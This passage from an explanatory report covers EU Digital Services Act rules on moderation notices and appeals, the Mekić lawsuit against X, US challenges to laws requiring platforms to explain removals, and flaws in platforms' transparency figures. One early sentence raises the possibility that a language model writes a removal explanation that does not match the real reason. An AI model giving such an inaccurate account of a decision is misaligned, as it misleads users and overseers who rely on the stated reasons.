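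The first notice gives too little information. Article 17 requires the platform to state what action it took and, if relevant, where and for how long the action applies. The platform must also give the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, why the post broke that rule, and the ways to contest the decision. If it used software to detect the post or to make the decision, it must say so. The article does not expressly require the platform to mention exceptions to the rule, but the notice must be specific enough for her to use her remedies effectively. Without the words about quotation, she might not realise that she has a good case.

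Even the second notice leaves out the score, the threshold and the words that raised the score, because Article 17 does not require them, though it does require the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision". Some platforms may have a classifier remove a post and a language model write the explanation afterwards. The explanation could then give a reason that played no part in the removal. That would arguably breach Article 17, but the user would have no way of finding out.

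The duty also covers demotion, lost advertising income, suspended accounts and shadowbanning. If the platform has the user's contact details, it must send the statement by the time the restriction takes effect. The only general exception is deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, such as spam from fake accounts.

Article 20 gives her at least six months from the notice to complain to the platform, free of charge. She does not have to make legal arguments or cite particular laws, according to the DSA's recitals, which explain its articles. If her complaint shows that the comment broke no law or rule, the platform must restore it without undue delay. It must also send her a reasoned decision, according to the text of Article 20 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

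People who report posts have the same right. If the man on the bus had posted his insult, and the platform had left it up after she reported it, she could contest that decision. Article 20 therefore covers both wrongful removals and wrongful decisions to leave a post up, the two errors that a threshold trades against each other, at least where somebody notices them.

Micro and small enterprises must give users a statement of reasons, but they don't have to offer the internal appeal. A gardening forum with two employees, for example, would have to explain why it removed a post but wouldn't have to hear an appeal.

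### What "not solely" requires of a reviewer

The DSA lets platforms remove a post by software alone. Its limit on automation applies to the appeal: qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform must make it "not solely on the basis of automated means". Platforms could organise that in at least three ways:

- A reviewer reads the comment and the complaint, then decides.
- A language model recommends a decision, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it.
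- A language model decides, and staff check a sample of its decisions each week.

Having a person read each complaint clearly satisfies the article. Checking a weekly sample is supervision in some sense, but no human would have contributed to the decision in most individual appeals. Sampling is also hard to reconcile with the recital on complaints, which calls for "human review where automated means are used". Recitals help courts interpret an article but do not create duties, so a platform could still try to defend the practice.

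The arrangement where a model recommends and a person decides is the difficult one, because it could be a real review or a formality, depending on how the reviewer works. European data-protection authorities faced a similar question about decisions "based solely on automated processing" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under their 2018 guidelines, a token gesture is not enough, and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. For the bus comment, a competent reviewer would at least need to understand the language and have time to read the comment and the woman's explanation. A reviewer who sees only the comment and "hate speech, 99.5%" has little basis for a different decision.

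Platforms would probably be most tempted to save money by cutting the time reviewers spend on each complaint. Very large platforms decided about 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. At one minute each, that is about 755,000 hours of work, or roughly 840 full-time reviewers if each works 900 hours in six months. At five minutes each, it is about 4,200 reviewers. They would be spread across all the very large platforms that reported outcomes, which include some of the richest companies in the world. Actual staffing would have to be higher because complaints arrive in many languages and at an uneven rate.

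The DSA requires less human involvement than campaigners want. EFF asks for human moderators to decide appeals, and Dutch groups have asked for a human to be involved before an account is blocked. According to Waag Futurelab's *What's beyond the ban?*, a law firm wrote to Meta in May 2026 on behalf of two digital-rights groups and several organisations, most of them queer, whose accounts Meta had blocked. They demanded that Meta block no account unless a human being had established a serious reason. They also asked which rule each organisation had broken and whether a person or a machine had decided, and they asked for a named contact.

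Article 17 of the DSA already entitles the account holders to know which rule was applied and how automation was used. The demand that a human review every block before it takes effect goes further than the DSA, which expressly anticipates restrictions imposed "exclusively by automated means". Most of the accounts have since been restored.

### 165 million contested decisions

According to the European Commission, users appealed about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

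Other figures put the share higher. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta, and 35% of those challenges succeeded, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. For the second half of 2025, Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports that very large platforms publish in a common format. They had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%:

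| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| All services that reported outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

The gap between 30% and 39% may reflect a real rise in reversals, but it could also come from which complaints were counted. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints in that half-year and did not report how any of them ended. Maynard leaves them out. Counting them all as unsuccessful lowers the share from 39% to 28%, slightly below the Commission's figure.

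Google Shopping, SHEIN and Amazon also raise the total, with about 2.8 million of the 17.7 million reversals. Without these shopping services, the share is about 35%. Getting a product relisted has little in common with contesting an accusation of hate speech, and none of these totals counts hate speech separately.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". It is tempting to read it that way, but a platform can have a low reversal rate because it makes few mistakes or because it refuses to admit them. Take two invented platforms that each remove 1,000 posts:

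| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 300 |
| Appeals | 50 | 50 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 25 | 40 |
| Posts restored on appeal | 20 | 5 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 10% |
| True error rate | 10% | 30% |

Platform B makes three times as many mistakes but has a quarter of the reversal rate, because its reviewers reject nearly every appeal. Anyone who compared only the reversal rates would recommend the wrong platform.

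In general, if *a* is the share of removals that users appeal, then

error rate = *a* × (share of appealed removals that were wrong) + (1 − *a*) × (share of other removals that were wrong).

The reversal rate estimates the share of appealed removals that were wrong, but only if the reviewers are right. Like YouTube's reinstatement rate in 2020, it leaves out the removals that nobody appealed. For Platform A, the share of all removals that were wrong is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 7.9%, or about 10%, and three-quarters of that comes from the 950 removals without an appeal.

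A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, either. A shop may have supplied a missing safety certificate with its complaint. If the Antwerp woman's comment had been shorter and less clear than the one in this example, the classifier could not have identified who was speaking, and she might have explained that in her complaint.

YouTube's low reversal rate of 9.6% is hard to interpret by itself. Article 23 lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from people who often submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Very large platforms did this about 1.65 million times in the half-year, and YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of those suspensions. YouTube may receive an unusual number of worthless appeals, or it may dismiss appeals too quickly. Either would explain both the low reversal rate and the many suspensions. To distinguish between these explanations, independent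 reviewers would have to examine a random sample of YouTube's removals, including those that nobody contested.

The totals do show that platforms changed millions of decisions after users complained. Many of those posts and accounts would presumably have stayed restricted without the complaints.

### The text box missing from Facebook and Instagram

Facebook and Instagram users could appeal a moderation decision, but they could not say why they thought it was wrong. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. On 24 October 2025, it announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively or report illegal content easily (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

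According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the finding on appeals was that users did not appear able to add explanations or supporting evidence. If the classifier had missed the context of a comment, the user therefore had no way to give the reviewer that context.

The Irish media regulator, which oversees Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland, had passed dozens of user complaints to the Commission. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reports that officials in Brussels had hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms, and that one official cited the difficulty of appealing when Meta blocks a Facebook page. The owner of a blocked page may need to prove ownership, which is hard without attaching a document.

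Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools to comply. The finding was preliminary, not a ruling, and the company had the right to examine the file, reply and propose remedies.

Meta chose to propose remedies. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made these commitments legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta will add a text box in which users can explain their complaint, and let them attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

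Meta will change its reporting process more. Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories of illegal content instead of writing a legal explanation. Meta will also remove "emotionally manipulative language", such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.

The text box is a small change that greatly affects what an appeal can achieve. Appeals have lacked this very basic feature, and by the deadline at the end of March 2027, the DSA will have applied to Facebook and Instagram for more than three and a half years.

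Critics doubt that it will be enough. Ströbele Romero (2026), in the German article *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (roughly, "Meta makes superficial improvements"), points out that Meta appears to use automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate. A text box works only if a person, or at least a competent system, considers what the user writes in it. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, has recorded more than 700 cases of suspected censorship across Europe this year, over 360 of them in EU countries. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the attached evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for firm deadlines for lifting wrongful blocks.

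Article 20 requires timely decisions but sets no deadline, and a business that depends on its page can lose most of a season's income while it waits. The rule against deciding appeals solely by automated means already applies to Meta, so the question about automation is partly one of enforcement. The published commitments improve what users can include in an appeal, but they don't describe how Meta's staff will handle it.

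The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case does not mean it has found Meta compliant with every rule on reporting, and that it could open new proceedings. It has none open on Meta's moderation or complaint procedures. The rest of its investigation continues and concerns other matters, including deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content. Meta has avoided a fine on these points, and users will get a better form much sooner than if the two sides had spent years in court. That is a reasonable bargain if the Commission checks what happens to the forms.

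### An account restricted without notice in Amsterdam

Users can also enforce the DSA themselves. Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, enforced it against X, formerly Twitter, after the platform's software misclassified a political post as child sexual exploitation material.

On 11 October 2023 Mekić posted about an article from NOS, the Dutch public broadcaster. The article reported criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse images. It contained the term "child porn", according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. X's system flagged the post and restricted his account. This was much the same mistake as a classifier flagging the bus comment because it contains a slur, but here the restriction applied to everything he posted.

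Mekić found out two days later, when other users told him they could not find him. His name no longer came up as a suggestion, his posts were missing from search results, and people who did not follow him no longer saw them in their timelines. He wrote to X and received an automatic reply saying that a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases". X's lawyers did not tell him which post had caused the restriction until January 2024, after he had sued. They also told him that the post had broken no rule and that X had lifted the restriction.

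The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on 5 July that X had breached Article 17. X argued that the article covers only restrictions on specific posts, whereas X had restricted an entire account. The judge replied that hiding the account includes hiding the posts. None of X's messages met the article's requirements. The automatic reply did not mention that X had taken any action, and the lawyers' letter omitted the ways to contest the restriction.

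X also argued that it could not be expected to send such notices because the platform has so many posts. The judge answered that X "cannot hide behind" its size. X had given no evidence that compliance would be disproportionate, and the DSA requires more of large platforms than of small ones.

Mekić won $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the days when X restricted his account. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, writes that this is, to his knowledge, the first award of damages under the DSA. However, the judge awarded the money because X had broken its contract with a paying customer. A user with a free account would have had no fee to recover. The court also declined to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully, or to order a statement of reasons, because Mekić had by then learned the reasons, which X disclosed only during the lawsuit.

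The court did order X to set up a proper contact point under Article 12, which entitles users to a way to communicate that does not rely only on automated tools. X would have to pay €100 for each day it failed to do so, up to €100,000.

Mekić learned more through the GDPR. In a parallel case the same month, the district court ordered X to disclose information about the automated decision, on penalty of €4,000 a day (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). The order covered reputation scores, labels and notes from "Guano", X's internal system for logging moderation actions on an account. Article 17 would not have entitled him to any of these. X offered him some of the information if he signed a confidentiality agreement. He refused, and X later released the notes with large parts blacked out.

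On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal again ordered X to give Mekić extensive access to his data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). He had by then received only about 10% of it, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). Mekić, who is legally trained, had spent two and a half years getting this far over a restriction that lasted days, and few people whose posts disappear would attempt the same.

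### The burden of explaining every removal

X's argument about scale had little success in Amsterdam, but it is the main objection to a right to reasons, and American courts have taken it more seriously. A platform that removes millions of posts a day would have to explain millions of decisions, and the cost might lead it to remove less abuse. There is also a constitutional objection in the United States. Choosing which posts to publish can be a form of speech, so a law that makes each choice expensive may burden the platform's expression.

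In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws requiring platforms to explain why they removed posts. Florida required a "thorough rationale" for each removal within seven days, including how the platform had found the post and what algorithms it had used. Users could claim up to $100,000 in damages. Texas required the largest platforms to give a reason and allow an appeal, generally decided within 14 weekdays. Both laws also limited what platforms could remove, because their sponsors believed technology companies were suppressing conservative opinions. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws.

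The courts started from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, found the requirement for thorough explanations probably unconstitutional. YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter of 2021. If one in a million of those removals had led to a successful claim for the maximum amount, YouTube would have owed $100 million for the quarter. A company facing that risk might well stop removing comments it would rather not host.

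Four months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, came to the opposite conclusion about that state's milder requirement. It reasoned that the platforms already had complaint and appeal procedures and would only have to expand them.

In July 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice*. A majority wrote that compiling and moderating a feed like Facebook's is expressive activity protected by the First Amendment. But the Court did not decide whether a state may demand individual explanations. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, and the lower courts had focused on a few famous feeds without working out what else the laws covered, such as direct messages or online marketplaces. The Court sent both cases back for the lower courts to consider, service by service, whether the required explanations would unduly burden expression. In November 2024, the Fifth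 Circuit returned the Texas case to the trial court to establish the facts.

In a related ruling in September 2024, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit went further and blocked parts of a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The judges thought this probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. By the same reasoning, an American court might treat parts of an EU-style notice differently, because "Software removed your comment on 3 March" is a plain fact, while "Your comment is hateful because it demeans a religious group" is much closer to an opinion. The user most needs the second sentence, though, because it explains the decision.

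The best reply to the cost objection is that the DSA requires less than Florida's law did. Its notices must be as specific as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and platforms need not describe their algorithms. Its exception for deceptive commercial content probably covers a good part of YouTube's billion comments. It also does not give every user a claim to a fixed sum like Florida's $100,000. Software that has labelled a post and matched it to a rule can fill in most of a notice. The expensive part is therefore reviewing appeals, and only a minority of users appeal. Justice Alito, who agreed with the outcome in *Moody* but not with the majority's reasoning, remarked that platforms already made similar disclosures voluntarily and under the DSA without disaster.

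The DSA also lets platforms keep their own standards for lawful speech. Texas required explanations but also banned platforms from removing posts for their viewpoint, whereas a platform in the EU may prohibit lawful insults if it states the rule and applies it fairly. This freedom makes the burden of required explanations smaller, but it does not resolve an American constitutional claim, because a required explanation can burden speech even when the platform sets its own rules.

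Some objectors worry that explanations will teach spammers and other abusers how to evade detection. The Amsterdam appeal judges could test a similar claim because they read X's unredacted notes. X mostly failed to show how disclosing a given label to Mekić would help anyone circumvent its systems, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The judges let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which could have shown bots how fast its defences react. Those narrow exceptions suggest that a platform can protect its defences without keeping the whole decision secret, though judges can examine one user's file more easily than millions of notices.

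Leerssen has raised the cost objection himself and accepts that Article 17 could one day become too onerous, in which case judges might exempt the most trivial restrictions or read the spam exception more broadly. For now he considers the worry mostly theoretical, because the more pressing problem is that major platforms often give no reasons. He also notes that some restrictions are much harder to detect than Mekić's. Anyone can search for a missing account, but a user whose posts a platform quietly ranks lower may never have enough evidence to complain.

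## What the transparency data show and hide

The DSA requires platforms to publish data on their moderation, so oversight does not depend only on users who notice a restriction and complain. Platforms must submit individual decisions to a public database and publish totals in regular reports. In principle, outsiders could combine the two to learn how often automated systems make mistakes, but so far they have mainly learned how differently platforms count.

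### One database and one report format

The European Commission has run the DSA Transparency Database since September 2023. An online platform that restricts a post or an account must send the database a statement of reasons "without undue delay". When a platform removes the Antwerp woman's comment about the bus, the statement gives the ground for removal, the kind of restriction and the use of automation. Anyone can search and download these statements, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. But they leave out the comment itself, so researchers can count removals but cannot check whether any were justified.

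Each report gives totals for a whole period. The largest platforms must publish one at least every six months and most other services once a year, though small companies are exempt. Companies used their own formats until the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a machine-readable template. The largest platforms first used it in reports published in February 2026, which covered the second half of 2025, and most published a second round in August. The template has the same content categories as the database, so outsiders can check one against the other, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) points out. Companies can also correct a report after publication. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) reached version 2.0 about a month after its first release.

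### Comparing 630 million records

In May 2026, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, made the first systematic comparison. They collected all 630 million records that eight large platforms had sent to the database for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' reports. One number that should match is the count of actions that each platform took on its own initiative against violations of its terms:

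| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

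For Facebook and Instagram, the numbers of actions reported and filed agree to within about 7%. YouTube reported more than 100 times as many actions as it had filed. Snapchat filed 1.76 million records under another heading, as responses to notices of illegal content, although its report counted only 2,961 such actions. Even if all of those records belonged in the table, most of the gap between Snapchat's reported and filed figures would remain.

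X's records are close to useless for studying hate speech. The company files them only for illegal content, so they omit what it removes under its own rules. It filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and then had a median delay of about a month. It labelled nearly all of its roughly 218,000 records as synthetic media and only a few dozen as text, although the platform consists largely of short written posts.

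The platforms also contradict themselves about automation. X marked nearly all its records as not automated but also recorded acting on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled no database records as fully automated. Pinterest claims very high levels of full automation in its report, but most of its records describe non-automated detection followed by a partly automated decision.

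This discrepancy is large enough to change what a researcher would conclude about hate speech. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, reports 923,388 removals for hateful conduct in the EU, of which 453,083 were automated. A researcher using the report would conclude that software made about half of these removals, while one using the labels on Facebook's database records would conclude that software never made one by itself.

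Some of this probably comes from vague definitions. A company might call a removal "partially automated" because people labelled the examples that trained the classifier, even if nobody looked at the post in question. Trujillo and colleagues also suspect that separate teams at the same company prepare the records and the reports, and they want the Commission to define the terms more precisely. The labels could also affect users, because Article 17 requires notices to disclose the use of automation. If Facebook's notices use the same label as its records, people whose posts were removed by software may wrongly believe that a person was involved. Trujillo and colleagues compared only the public data, so their study doesn't show what users were told.

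### Perfect accuracy with half the violations missed

The common template has fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of platforms' automated moderation. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. These figures cover all its policies, including those on spam and nudity, so they do not show how well the company handles hate speech.

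An accuracy of 1.00 is compatible with missing almost half of all violations as long as violations are rare. Suppose that Facebook's systems score a million posts, of which 4,000 break a rule:

| | Posts |
|---|---|
| Break a rule and removed | 2,080 |
| Break a rule and left up | 1,920 |
| Harmless and removed | 87 |
| Harmless and left up | 995,913 |

The systems judge 997,993 posts correctly, or 99.8%, which rounds to 1.00.

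More generally, if *p* is the share of posts that break a rule, *r* the recall and *q* the precision, then

share of posts misjudged = *p* × [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*)/*q*].

In the brackets, 1 − *r* is the term for missed violations and *r*(1 − *q*)/*q* is the term for wrongful removals. For Facebook, the two terms add up to about 0.50, nearly all of it from missed violations. Accuracy therefore rounds to 1.00 whenever violating posts make up less than about 1% of those scored.

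Before the template existed, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a poor filter can still have high accuracy. They tested a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. On 1.7 million comments from the Civil Comments data, it was nearly 95% accurate, even though it found only 33% of the toxic comments and 42% of what it removed was not toxic. They argued that regulators should read "accuracy" in the DSA as precision and recall, because a wrongful removal interferes with someone's freedom of expression and a missed violation can leave someone exposed to discrimination. The template now asks for both measures, along with plain accuracy.

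The same formula can be turned around to estimate *p*, the share of violating posts in whatever set each platform used for its figures. This assumes that a platform calculated all three measures on the same posts:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
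| YouTube, without ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

In TikTok's test, 96% of the videos broke its rules, so they cannot have been a sample of ordinary videos. TikTok may have used videos that its software or its users had already flagged. Recall on such a set leaves out violations that nobody flagged, which it should count. TikTok's recall of 0.94 and Facebook's of 0.52 therefore do not show that TikTok catches a larger share of violations. Facebook's lower figure may well be the more informative one.

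Snapchat's accuracy figure of 0.84 must come from different posts, or a different way of averaging, than its precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.95. With a recall of 0.95, its systems would find 950 of every 1,000 violations and miss 50. With a precision of 0.94, they would also remove about 61 harmless posts. That makes about 111 mistakes among 1,061 posts, an accuracy of about 0.90, and counting the harmless posts that the systems correctly left alone would raise it further.

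YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is nearly as hard to believe. If even half of its 30 million own-initiative actions were automated and correct, that recall would mean users in the EU had posted about 10 billion violating items in six months. YouTube more likely used an unusual definition of recall.

The European Commission's instructions allow such differences because they require platforms to describe their method but do not prescribe one. The Commission asks for recall "for automatically removed content", but a set of only removed posts contains no missed violations, so its recall would always be 1.

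Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a random sample of removed posts. Estimating recall well takes much more work, because they also have to look for violations among the posts that the platform left up. If one in 1,000 of those posts breaks a rule, reviewers would need to label about 96,000 to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value. Wei and colleagues propose sorting the posts by a classifier's score and having people label a sample at each level, with more labels where the classifier is less reliable. In their simulation this saved up to half the work. A bad classifier would make the method less efficient but would not bias the result, because people still make the final judgements.

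### Figures by language

Platforms are supposed to break these measures down by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 languages, and X did so for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts. A country figure for Belgium, for example, would combine moderation in Dutch, French and German.

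The overall accuracy figure in Meta's last report before the common format hides large differences between languages. Meta then measured accuracy by its "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, but for ordinary posts on Facebook it was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Even the lowest rate for any language, 5.9% for Slovenian, was above the overall figure. The overall rate probably includes many fake accounts and other items with no language, which users seldom get back.

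These reversal rates also depend on who appeals and how readily reviewers admit a mistake, so the software is not necessarily worse in Italian than in Slovenian.

### Appeals over hate speech on Facebook

Unlike the EU-wide totals, the same report separates hate speech from other policies. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 197,216 complaints about removals for hateful conduct and restored 22,804 posts, or about 12%. The rate was 35% for complaints about all removals of ordinary posts and 55% for complaints about adult nudity removals.

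Facebook's low reversal rate for hate-speech removals may mean that these removals are more reliable than its others, but it could also reflect a weak appeals process. A reviewer can see on a second look that a photograph of a statue is not pornography, but may need to know who wrote a slur and why in order to judge it. The Commission preliminarily found that Facebook users could not add an explanation to their appeals.

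People who complained that Facebook had demoted a post as hateful did much better, winning 4,358 of 9,516 cases, or 46%. That fits how Meta uses demotion, since it can demote a post without finding that the post broke a rule.

The common format has made figures like these harder to get. Its complaints table has no column for the policy involved, so a platform can complete it without revealing how many hate-speech appeals succeeded. Researchers can now compare total reversals across platforms, but they can no longer count on getting a breakdown by policy, which would be the most useful one here.

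### A minimum for wrongful removals

Because people choose whether to appeal, the reversal rate is a poor estimate of how often a platform is wrong. In November 2026, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who all work at Meta, showed in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that reversals can still give a minimum for wrongful removals, regardless of who appeals. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not test the method on any platform's records.

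Suppose a platform removes *D* posts, of which *F* did not break its rules, and restores *R* of them after appeals. If each restored post was wrongly removed, the restored posts are some of the *F* wrongful removals. Then *R* cannot be larger than *F*, and

share of removals that were wrongful = *F*/*D* ≥ *R*/*D*.

The share of removed posts restored on appeal gives a minimum for the share wrongly removed, though a low one if few people appeal. Of the two invented platforms compared earlier, Platform A restored 20 of 1,000 removed posts and Platform B restored 5, so at least 2% of A's removals and 0.5% of B's were wrong. The real shares were 10% and 30%. This method is of little use for a platform that rejects nearly every appeal.

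The number of removals reversed on appeal is more useful when a platform has set a limit on wrongful removals. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes 1,000,000 posts, aims for no more than 3% of removals to be wrong, and reverses 47,000 on appeal. The target allows 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform has missed it.

Some of the reversals may themselves have been unwarranted, for instance because a reviewer restored a post as a goodwill gesture. If *e* is the share of such reversals and *b* the target, the platform has still missed its target as long as

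(1 − *e*) × *R*/*D* > *b*, which means *e* < 1 − *bD*/*R*.

The platform could defend its record only by arguing that more than about 36.2% of its own reversals were unwarranted (1 − 30,000/47,000). It could also tell that it had missed the target before every appeal finished, once about 64% of the 47,000 reversals had come in.

The conclusion depends on several conditions:

- Every reversal belongs to one of the million removals, and the platform counts each removal once.
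- The reviewer applied the same policy, just as strictly, to the same evidence as the original decision.
- The platform's upper limit for unwarranted reversals is correct.
- The platform set the target in advance for this particular group of removals.

The condition about evidence is awkward for hate speech. If a reviewer restores a comment because its author explained that she was quoting her attacker, the decision is based on new information and does not count towards the minimum. Meta's new text box should help more people win such appeals, but the calculation would often exclude the resulting reversals.

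User reports set a similar limit on recall. If the platform also left up 140,000 violating posts until people reported them, its recall cannot be above 1,000,000/1,140,000, or about 88%, even if all million removals were correct. This holds only if the million includes every violating post in that category that the platform removed by any route.

Neither calculation can show that a platform is doing well. A company can avoid a bad result by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes. The method counts a decision as wrong only if it breaks the platform's own rules, so it cannot detect an unfair rule or discrimination. Groups that appeal less also get less protection from the method.

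### Why the EU reports do not allow the check

Platforms report the precision they achieved, but current EU rules do not require them to declare a target to compare it with. On Facebook in early 2025, restored posts came to about 2.5% of removals for hateful conduct. If Meta had promised in advance that no more than 2% of removals would be wrong, that figure would at least have warranted an explanation.

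Meta's counts of complaints and restored posts for a given period may not cover the same cases. Meta notes that some of the restored posts may relate to complaints from an earlier period. The common format also does not link reversals to a policy.

Agarwal and colleagues explain that comparing reversals with a platform's reported precision does not test the quality of moderation. Suppose an audit of a random sample concludes that at most 4% of removals were wrong. If the audit is right and the reversals are sound, reversals cannot exceed 4% of removals, however good or bad the system is. A higher figure would reveal a fault in the audit or the appeal records, but the comparison would not detect a decline in moderation that the audit had measured correctly.

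The comparison is even less informative if a platform calculates its precision from appeals, because both figures then come from the same reversals. The EU rules do not forbid this. Meta's overturn rate of 4.1% for early 2025 corresponds to a precision of 95.9%, almost exactly the 0.96 that Facebook reported for the following six months. This may be a coincidence, since a sample audit could easily produce the same number. Meta's worldwide measure of enforcement precision, which is not limited to automated removals, was lower, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

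Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target for each defined group of removals, set independently of appeals. They concede that companies would be tempted to choose targets they were sure to meet, so they would require each company to publish the goal it uses internally and explain any change to it. That would help only if regulators could find out what the internal goal was, because companies would have an incentive to publish an easier one.

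### Judging systems or single posts

A target for a million removals fits an argument associated with the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, that oversight should examine whole moderation systems rather than single posts. Reviewing one comment does not show how many harmless posts the platform's threshold removes or how many hateful ones it leaves up, and restoring the comment does not change the threshold.

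Reviewing individual posts can help only the people who appeal. In early 2025, Facebook received about one complaint for every five removals for hateful conduct. If the uncontested removals included many mistakes, a regulator could help the affected users only by examining the system that removed their posts.

One objection to relying on error-rate targets is that individuals still need a remedy. A platform that meets a 3% target on a million removals may still remove 30,000 posts wrongly. Good average performance would not restore Francie Latour's post about the man who insulted her sons. An overall target can also hide unequal errors, because a platform could meet it while removing far more harmless posts by speakers of African American English than by anyone else.

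System-level oversight also needs evidence from individual cases. The minimum estimate of wrongful removals is available only because people appeal. Danny Mekić's lawsuits established that software had restricted his account in 2023 and revealed some of X's internal moderation notes. Anyone who relied on X's database records for late 2025 would conclude that the company hardly used automation.

The argument for examining systems justifies regulators spending most of their effort there, but it doesn't justify weakening appeals. Examining systems also requires better data than the platforms now publish, as Snapchat's impossible accuracy figure shows. The DSA provides other sources by requiring annual independent audits of the largest platforms and letting approved researchers request internal data, which could include the posts that the public database leaves out.

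Only about 900 randomly chosen removals in one language would be needed to estimate a precision of around 90% to within two percentage points, and the sample would include posts whose authors never appealed. Choosing who decides which posts were hateful would be harder, since even trained native speakers agree only moderately.

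## Review by outsiders: Appeals Centre Europe and the Oversight Board

Users who disagree with a platform's decision can also ask people outside the company to review it. In the EU, they can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which decides thousands of disputes a year. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads anywhere in the world can appeal to the Oversight Board, which picks a small number of cases and uses them to press Meta to change its rules and systems.

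| | Appeals Centre Europe | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | Facebook, Instagram, Threads |
| Decisions | Over 10,200 from April 2025 to March 2026 | More than 50 in 2023 |
| Funding | Fees from platforms | A trust that Meta pays into |
| Power over a post | Platform may ignore the decision | Meta must comply |
| Power over rules and software | None | Recommendations that Meta must answer but may reject |

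### A dispute under Article 21

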